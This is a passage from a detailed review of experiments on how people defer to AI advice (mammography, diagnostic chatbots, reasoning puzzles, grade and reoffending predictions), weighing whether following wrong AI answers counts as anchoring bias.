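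MASAI cannot rule out automation bias, partly because the second radiologist in its control group could also be anchored by seeing the first one's assessment before making her own. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If a colleague's assessment is as influential in mammography, MASAI compared two procedures that could both anchor readers. The trial also did not record why cancers were missed, so nobody knows how many of the roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group a radiologist would have caught without seeing a low score. A much larger English trial may reduce the remaining uncertainty about outcomes. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

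### The first impression of a system as an anchor

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make the AI credible. This suggests that an early belief about how good the system is can also act as an anchor, alongside the suggestion for the case at hand. A person may then adjust that belief too little in light of new evidence. In the marking example, the teacher might find the program's marks for the first ten essays sensible and keep trusting it after several strange ones.

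Trusting a system after a good start is not in itself a bias. Dratsch's system was right 70 percent of the time in the main set, and a system with that accuracy would get ten cases in a row right less than 3 percent of the time. A radiologist who saw ten correct suggestions therefore had strong evidence that the system was more accurate than that. She would show a bias only if she kept believing this after the errors began. We cannot tell from Dratsch's experiment how much the good start contributed, because every radiologist had the same one.

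Nourani and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, did vary whether people first saw the strengths or the weaknesses of a system that displays reasons for its answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in this study who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors.

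Beck and colleagues then tested first impressions with a much larger group and found no such effect. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. As in Dratsch's study, the researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure beside it, such as the company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven, four wrong and three correct, were the same for everyone, and only these counted towards the results.

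Participants who had started with three errors did not do significantly better or worse on these seven tables than those who had started with three correct figures. They accepted about as many wrong figures and rejected about as many right ones. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have detected a medium or large effect.

The manipulation may have been too weak, however. Three tables are fewer than Dratsch's ten, and everyone had already worked through a positive and a negative example in the tutorial. Early errors also spoil people's impression only if they notice them, and participants missed many. They caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A run of plausible mistakes might leave the same impression as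 a run of correct answers. This result is compatible with Nourani's if first impressions matter when a system's strengths and weaknesses are easy to see.

The experiment varied two other conditions. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure, and they flagged fewer. Beck and colleagues stress that these participants missed more wrong figures as a result. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, a difference that disappeared in the regression analysis. The extra work seems to have made people readier to accept the figure on the screen, whether it was right or wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

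Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of the three manipulations. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with beliefs about AI too strong for a few examples to change.

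The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. Their advantage also depended on the AI being wrong in four of seven cases, which favours anyone inclined to reject its answers. For example, suppose a sceptic catches 70 percent of wrong figures and accepts 60 percent of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 55 percent and accepts 75 percent. In Beck's mix of cases, the sceptic would score about 66 percent and the enthusiast about 64. If the AI were wrong in only one case in ten, the sceptic would score 61 percent and the enthusiast 73.

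## Physicians and puzzle solvers given wrong chatbot answers

In the experiments described so far, people saw the automated answer whether or not they wanted it. Chatbot users usually have to ask for an answer, and can choose not to when they trust their own judgement. Two research teams tested whether this choice protects people from being misled by wrong answers. They let participants decide whether to consult a chatbot, and made some of its answers wrong without telling them.

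### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output. The trial required at least 10 hours of training, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

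Half of the physicians could consult error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. They intended the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but detectable by trained doctors. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

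For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Choosing the best diagnosis as the most likely earned 18 points, and choosing a reasonable alternative earned 9. Each plausible diagnosis on the list, correct finding and good next step earned 1 point.

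In the preprint, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 percent, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

The second result adds little independent support to the first, because the top diagnosis counts for so much of the overall score. In the team's first registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best answer for the top diagnosis earned only 2 points, the same as a completely correct finding. Under that scheme, physicians who were misled about the diagnosis but reasoned well otherwise would have lost far fewer points. Each physician worked on six cases, but the preprint's interval is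 about as narrow as it would be if every answer had come from a different physician, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The 14-point average understates the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the recommendations in the affected group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians never consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

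The course did not fully protect the physicians from the chatbot's wrong answers, but it may have helped. All 44 had taken it, so this trial can't show whether untrained physicians' scores would have dropped more. The trial also had no group working without a chatbot, but an earlier Pakistani trial did. In that trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4 percent, and those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6 percent.

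Qazi's physicians with partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent, slightly higher than the earlier physicians with unaltered advice. This suggests that the cases or the grading differed too much for these scores to show that partly wrong advice is much better than none.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people working without a chatbot. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in all, used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) explains the best-known problem, which asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball.

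The ball costs 5 cents. If its price in dollars is b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b = 0.05. The answer that comes to mind immediately is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Participants answered seven reworded problems of this kind. Those with a chatbot had GPT-4o in a window beside the problem and could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Otherwise it behaved normally.

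In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on a little over half of the problems. People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the problems correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. The chatbot group's averages include problems on which participants never opened the chat.

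People with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly better overall, at about 51 percent, because the gain was larger than the loss. If they had behaved the same way with a worse chatbot, access to it would have lowered their average only if it was wrong on more than about 64 percent of the problems.

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for people without it. Confidence exceeded accuracy in both groups, by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 without it. Participants who happened to get more problems with wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

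### Why reports give both 73 and 80 percent

Some accounts of Shaw and Nave's research say that people accepted 73 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and others say 80 percent. Both figures count only the trials on which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The rate was 79.8 percent in the first experiment and 73.2 percent across all three, a pool that includes people whom the researchers paid for correct answers. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7 percent of these trials, and rejected it but were still wrong on the remaining 7.1 percent.

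Both figures of about 80 percent cover only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot, and they often didn't consult it. In the first experiment, they consulted it on 52.8 percent of the problems for which it was set to be wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all such problems.

The chatbot also didn't cause all of the wrong answers that people "accepted". It gave the wrong answers that people tend to give on their own, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having followed it. Such false confirmations can't be identified here because participants didn't record a first answer.

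The comparison with people working alone gives a rough estimate of the chatbot's effect. If the chatbot could affect an answer only when the participant opened the chat, the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the 52.8 percent of problems on which they did, a loss of about 27 points on those problems. Participants would have got about 46 percent of them right without the chatbot, but got about 19 percent right with its wrong advice. By this estimate, the advice more than halved the number of correct answers on those problems, though most of the wrong answers would have been wrong anyway.

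### Time limits, pay and ability

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. The limit made people less accurate. On one problem, people working without the chatbot were right 32.6 percent of the time with the limit and 46.9 percent without it. But the limit did not clearly make people more deferential. Those with the limit opened the chat about as often as those without it, and after opening it they followed wrong advice on 72.3 percent of trials, compared with 74.6 percent without the limit. In the pooled data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. Röseler and colleagues similarly found no stronger anchoring under a time limit in the river estimates.

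Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased uncritical acceptance relative to successful rejection. This happened largely because, under time pressure, people who rejected a wrong answer more often failed to find the right one. Some of them may have run out of time, since the researchers scored unanswered problems as wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they asked the chatbot for advice and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of all the chatbot's advice.

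Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduce uncritical acceptance without eliminating it. Accuracy without the chatbot complicates this conclusion.

| Experiment and group | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

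Pay and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, but by about 22 points when there was no chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group. Each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, so the difference between these two drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful. The paid participants may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because they were working harder and solving more puzzles themselves. The experiment also combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped.

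In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed wrong advice less often. A similar explanation may apply here, since they were probably also better at the puzzles. Someone who has already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject an answer of 10 without being wary of AI. Trust in AI predicted behaviour more consistently. People who trusted it more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Attitudes toward AI also mattered in Beck's experiment with emissions figures. In both cases, the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them.

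### Is "cognitive surrender" something new?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. They build on the theory, popularised by Kahneman, that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2), and add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They distinguish surrender from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning. Nave gives the example of using a calculator in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

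They also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they take to mean specific errors of omission and commission. They describe surrender as a broader disposition to depend on AI, in which people stop deliberating altogether. The definitions do differ, because a person who copies a correct answer without thinking has surrendered but has made no error.

However, the experiments do not measure that difference. Shaw and Nave count a trial as surrender when the participant follows a wrong answer, which is an ordinary commission error. This includes people who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, as well as people who copied the answer without reading the explanation. They count a trial as offloading when the participant rejects a wrong answer and gets the problem right, even though someone who ignores the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone has not offloaded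 anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a preference for mental shortcuts and a belief in the system's superiority among the reasons for automation bias. Skitka's students were already describing something close to surrender in the 1990s. The more errors they made, the more strongly they agreed that their aid let them "off-load responsibility."

It is also unclear whether a theory of thinking needs a separate system for artificial advisers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice written by people reduced accuracy whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI. In the Wharton article, Shaw responds to this kind of doubt by saying that human experts know one field, are not always available and usually show some uncertainty, while a chatbot answers confidently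 on any subject at any time. That is a good reason to expect people to defer to chatbots more often, but these experiments could not test it because they had no human adviser for comparison.

For now, the results are best read as evidence of automation bias. To show that surrender is more than automation bias, researchers would have to measure how much people thought before answering, for instance by asking them to explain why the answer was right.

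Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system can even be optimal. In an interview in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw describes the main issue as calibration, meaning whether people know if the AI is helping them think or thinking for them. Participants in the first two experiments had little chance to become calibrated because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

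### Planted errors and real ones

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3, an early language model, gave the tempting wrong answer to all three problems in the original Cognitive Reflection Test. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to make the same mistakes, and today's models reason far better than either model. Researchers who study the effects of wrong AI advice now usually have to insert the errors themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of ways to reduce automation bias, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again inserted errors into three of six cases.

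Using a chatbot that is wrong half the time gives researchers enough errors, which they can assign at random, to study how people respond to them. It does not show how much a real chatbot helps or harms people. If the gains and losses in Shaw and Nave's first experiment stayed the same, a chatbot that erred on one puzzle in twenty would raise average accuracy by about 23 points.

People might also respond differently to a real error than to a planted one. As with the simulated AI for mammograms, they may follow rare errors more readily than frequent ones. A strong model also tends to make its mistakes on harder questions, which a user cannot check by adding two prices. But the planted answers had the advantage of matching the participants' own intuition, which real errors may not do.

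Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI assistant made on its own rather than errors planted by researchers. They built the assistant, CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

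In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65 percent) and gave it up in 17 (35 percent). By a roughly equivalent measure, Shaw and Nave's participants lost almost 60 percent of the answers they would have got right, on problems where they consulted the chatbot. The physicians may have resisted better because of their expertise, or because they had already committed to an answer.

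The physicians' resistance depended heavily on the citations. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The researchers had asked them to assess every source before answering again, so they had not accepted the wrong answer blindly.

The citations may have persuaded the physicians, or physicians already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources generously, much as Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire that fitted the warning. Both explanations are possible because the researchers did not vary the citations at random, and the physicians saw the answer before they rated its sources.

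## Predicting grades and reoffending, and whether following the AI is a bias

A physician who abandons a correct diagnosis because a cited guideline seems to support the AI's wrong one has made a mistake, but she may have weighed the information sensibly. She shows anchoring bias only if she gave the AI more weight than its reliability warranted. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula that includes this weight and ran two experiments on anchoring to an AI. Jason Collins objects in the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025) that their participants behaved reasonably, given what the researchers had told them.

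### An AI described as 85 percent accurate

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether secondary school students would pass or fail a class. For each student they saw ten facts, such as past failures, absences, weekly study time and the parents' jobs. They also saw a prediction from an AI, a simple statistical model that used the same ten facts. They first practised on 15 students, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose the practice students to match that figure.

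The test covered 36 other students. For eight of them, the researchers displayed the opposite of a correct prediction. This left the AI right for 21 students, or 58 percent. Without the reversals it would have been right for 29, or 81 percent, close to the figure the participants had heard.

Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students, with the time limits in random order. For the eight reversed predictions, participants disagreed with the AI 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time helps people move away from an anchor.

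The evidence for this is thin. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the estimated effect is about one percentage point per second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Collins adds that the researchers did not preregister their analysis and could have tested the effect in many other ways. Time limits also had no clear effect on how far people followed an anchor in Röseler's river estimates or a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

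On the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI only about 10 percent of the time, although it was wrong about seven of them. Collins suspects a mistake in the chart because this figure is so low. If the figure is correct, people caught about half or more of the planted errors but few of the AI's own. That would make sense, because the AI made its own errors when a student's record suggested the wrong outcome, and the same record would mislead a person. The planted errors were easier to spot because the reversed predictions contradicted the record.

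### Giving people more time when the AI is unsure

Moving away from the AI's answer helps only when the answer is wrong. Rastogi and colleagues express this by splitting the accuracy of a person working with an AI into two parts:

accuracy = P(person agrees, if AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(person disagrees, if AI is wrong) × P(AI is wrong)

Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises the first part and lowers the second. It therefore seems sensible to spend limited time on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. The researchers proved that this is the best policy, assuming extra time improves decisions when the AI is unsure but not when it is confident.

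They tested the policy in a second experiment with 479 people and the same task. This time the AI lacked three useful facts that the participants could see, including how long the student studied each week. Its predictions were correct for 60 percent of the 40 test students. Accuracy was 70 percent on the 20 high-confidence predictions and therefore 50 percent, equal to chance, on the 20 low-confidence ones. The researchers again told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate.

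| Group | Seconds per student | Correct, all students | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, and told whether the AI was confident | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups. Extra time alone did little to help people resist the AI's wrong, low-confidence predictions. People did better on these cases when they also knew that the AI's confidence was low, but they still did much worse than the group without an AI. No group had this information without the adjusted time limits, so the experiment can't show whether the time contributed to the improvement.

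Every group got between 24 and 25 of the 40 students right, so the AI must have helped people with the other students by almost as much as it hurt them with the ten or so in the last column. People without the AI got about six of those ten right, while people with it got about four. That difference alone looks like clear evidence of harmful anchoring, but as Collins notes, whenever people followed fewer of the wrong predictions, they also followed fewer of the right ones.

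The policy also had an unexpected drawback. People who got more time when the AI was unsure, without knowing why, agreed with its confident predictions less often than people in the constant-time group (84 percent versus 88 percent). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that they came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time looking at its worst predictions.

### A formula with three weights

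To say what anchoring bias is, Rastogi and colleagues start from odds. If an answer is three times as likely to be right as wrong, its odds are 3. They model a person's final belief as a product of three terms:

posterior odds = (evidence odds)^α × (AI odds)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The prior odds express what the person believed before looking at the case. The evidence odds express how strongly the facts of the case favour the answer, and the AI odds express how strongly the AI's recommendation favours it. The person accepts the answer if the result is above 1. When all three exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief. Anchoring bias means β is above 1, so the person gives too much weight to the AI's recommendation. Confirmation bias means γ is above 1, so the person gives too much weight to their earlier belief.

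Suppose someone has no initial opinion about whether a student will pass, so the prior odds are 1. The AI predicts a pass, but the student's record is 3 to 1 against passing, so the evidence odds are 1/3. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, its odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Three people could then reason as follows.

| Person | Calculation | Posterior odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the AI is 70% accurate, β = 1 | 1/3 × 2.33 | 0.78 | Rejects the AI's answer |
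| Knows the AI is 70% accurate, β = 2 | 1/3 × 2.33² | 1.81 | Accepts it |
| Believes the AI is 85% accurate, β = 1 | 1/3 × 5.67 | 1.89 | Accepts it |

The second person is biased, while the third weighs everything fairly but holds a false belief about the AI, which she may have got from the researchers. Both accept the answer with nearly the same confidence, so researchers cannot tell them apart from their behaviour alone. The gap between the AI's stated accuracy (85 percent) and its true accuracy (58 percent) was even wider in the first experiment. A researcher who used the true figure would estimate a β of about 5 for someone who fairly weighed the stated one.

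The same problem affects confirmation bias. Someone who doubles the weight of a mild belief (γ = 2 with prior odds of 2) reaches exactly the same conclusion as someone with good reason for a stronger belief (γ = 1 with prior odds of 4).

Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI rather than estimating β. They argued that agreement increases with β. This is true, but agreement also increases with how accurate people believe the AI is.

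The formula also treats the evidence and the AI's answer as separate sources of information, but in the first experiment the AI used the same ten facts the participants saw. Someone who could combine those facts perfectly would learn nothing from the AI and should give it a β of 0. Someone who combines them badly can learn from the AI, but would still count some of the facts twice by giving it a β of 1. The fair weight therefore depends on the person as well as the AI, and nobody measured it.

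### Collins's objection

Collins argues that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for what the participants did. They had heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and their practice had confirmed it. People without the AI did better on the cases where it was wrong, but participants could have matched them only by ignoring the AI completely. In his view, using information is not a bias just because the information turns out to worsen a decision.

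Rastogi and colleagues admit they stated a high accuracy to induce anchoring. They defend this as realistic because an AI may perform worse on new cases than on those used to develop it, so its users would trust it too much. That is a good reason to study the situation, but it supports Collins's point. A person who trusts a system because of an outdated accuracy figure needs a correct one, and training her to resist anchors would not provide it.

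The objection doesn't excuse every case of following a wrong recommendation. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so no belief about the aid's reliability could justify following it when a gauge contradicted it. But many of them may never have looked at the gauge. The formula describes how people weigh what they have seen, so it doesn't cover people who didn't look.

Not checking can sometimes be reasonable too, according to Lieder and colleagues' "resource-rational" account of anchoring. In this account, people adjust away from an anchor only for as long as the likely gain in accuracy is worth the time and effort. Suppose the teacher believes that the marking program makes one serious mistake in every 20 essays, and that rereading an essay takes five minutes. If she reread them all, she would spend 100 minutes for each mistake she found. If the program improved to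 one mistake in 40, that would rise to 200 minutes. Once the program is accurate enough, it makes sense for her to accept its marks without checking, even though she knows that some are wrong.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use similar reasoning to explain why people accept a chatbot's output without checking it when a task demands more thought than they can give it. They still call this over-reliance, which they define as a behaviour rather than an attitude. The teacher can therefore over-rely on the program for some essays while following a policy that is reasonable across all of them.

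Rastogi and colleagues take the first experiment as support for the resource-rational account, since people with more time resisted more of the wrong predictions. But participants could not move on to the next student until the time had run out, so they saved no time by accepting the AI's answer quickly. Only the effort of thinking could have deterred them from reconsidering it. The account is hard to test if researchers can explain any amount of anchoring by assuming that thinking took enough effort, so they need to measure that effort separately.

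### Do people follow a better AI too little?

Collins also argues that people more often stray too far from good advice than stay too close to it. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people made forecasts and could choose to rely on a statistical model. People were more willing to use the model if they could change its forecasts. Among those who chose it, people who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points did about as well as the model alone, but those who could change ten of the forecasts as they liked did worse.

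*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In the same experiment, people also classified pictures of birds with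 the help of an equally accurate AI. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

In the hotel task, anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 73 percent. People scored lower because they rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This supports Collins, but people may still have been anchored, because the same people can accept many wrong answers and still reject some right ones, as Dratsch's less experienced radiologists did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If so, telling them to rely on it more, or less, would not solve the main problem.

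The experiments varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

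Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the results match the earlier pattern, and the two sets of studies barely overlap.

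One reason for the shortfall is that a strong AI leaves people few mistakes to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions about facts, long texts and deception. The AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when either side had it would have reached only about 78 percent. The best rule the researchers found for choosing between the answers used each side's confidence and reached 69.3 percent.

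Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two likeliest answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The researchers report that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. But a sensible person would also prefer the first suggestion if it is usually the better one.

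### Changing the risk score for the same defendant

The best reply to Collins is an earlier experiment by Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo on COMPAS, software that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Vaccaro and Waldo altered the COMPAS scores of 40 real defendants from Florida. One group of online participants saw each defendant's profile with a score three points too low, and another saw it with a score three points too high, on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants then gave their own risk scores.

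Participants who saw low scores gave an average estimate of 3.88, and those who saw high scores gave 5.96. Both groups read the same facts about the defendants, so only the displayed scores can explain the difference. The two displayed scores were never more than six points apart, so estimates moved by at least 35 percent of the gap. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average of 57 percent across the defendants.

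This design removes one uncertainty in Rastogi's experiments, where a participant who agreed with a wrong prediction might have reached the same answer alone. It also avoids the claim of 85 percent accuracy. Participants read that COMPAS used machine learning to predict crimes, but the description did not include how often it was right.

Even so, the experiment doesn't fully answer the objection. Collins accepts that advice influences people but denies that the influence is necessarily a bias. Someone who believes that COMPAS scores carry information about defendants should give a higher estimate when the score is higher, and nobody had told the participants that the scores were false. Vaccaro and Waldo cite an experiment in which judges threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter and gave an average of eight months after a high throw and five after a low one. The dice, like the wheel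 of fortune, were irrelevant to the question being asked, but a risk score is relevant, so people should move their estimates towards it to some extent.

Their other experiment with COMPAS suggests that the right amount may have been quite large. In it, 225 people predicted whether the same 40 defendants would reoffend, but only some of the people saw the real COMPAS scores. People without the scores were right 54.2 percent of the time. People with the scores were right 51.0 percent of the time, or 53.5 percent if they also read a warning about possible racial bias in the software. These differences could be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time, so people would probably have done better by following it more closely. An estimate that is clearly more accurate than one's own generally deserves more than half of the weight, so a shift of 57 percent is not obviously too much.

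To show a bias, an experimenter could tell participants that a score had been drawn at random and see whether it still changed their judgments. She could also ask how accurate they believed the software to be, and compare how far they shifted their judgments with how far that belief would justify shifting them. Or she could vary only whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. The order should make no difference if people weigh the evidence fairly, because Rastogi's formula multiplies its terms together.

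Vaccaro and Waldo's warning about proposals to keep a "human in the loop" as a safeguard against bad algorithms holds even if their participants behaved reasonably. If a false score moves a person's estimate by a third or more of the score's error, much of that error affects the defendant, whatever the person's reasons for trusting the score.

### The right weight for a better AI

In the example of the student whose record is 3 to 1 against the AI's answer, a person who weighs the evidence fairly will accept the answer only if the AI is more than 75 percent accurate. Accepting it would be a mistake if the AI were 70 percent accurate, as would rejecting it if the AI were 80 percent accurate. People who learned to resist one system's answers can therefore make errors if they keep resisting when a more accurate system replaces it.

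Medical diagnosis may be reaching this point for some kinds of cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as findings come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which includes 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A separate language model reveals each finding only when the system or the physician asks for it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 83 percent, physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36 percent, and physicians without them scored 22 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

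Suppose one of these physicians, using references, disagrees with the system about a difficult case, and one of them is right. If their errors were independent, the system would be right about nine times in ten. If physicians also tend to get wrong the cases that the system gets wrong, it would be right even more often. A physician who moved only halfway towards the system's diagnosis would be giving it too little weight, though moving halfway would be reasonable with an adviser about as good as herself.

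She could not apply these figures directly to her own patients, because the cases were simulated and the study did not measure patients' health outcomes. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that specialists usually handle such difficult cases and that the comparison did not include them, so a specialist's disagreement should count for more. It also reports that much of the system's progress came from stronger underlying models, so the right weight to give its advice may change with each new model.

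An average also hides the cases where the system is weak. On the deception questions in Xu's experiment, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right, so a user could not have relied on that confidence to decide when to check. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent assessments. The comparison could show how often, and in which kinds of cases, a physician is right when the system is wrong.

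## Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

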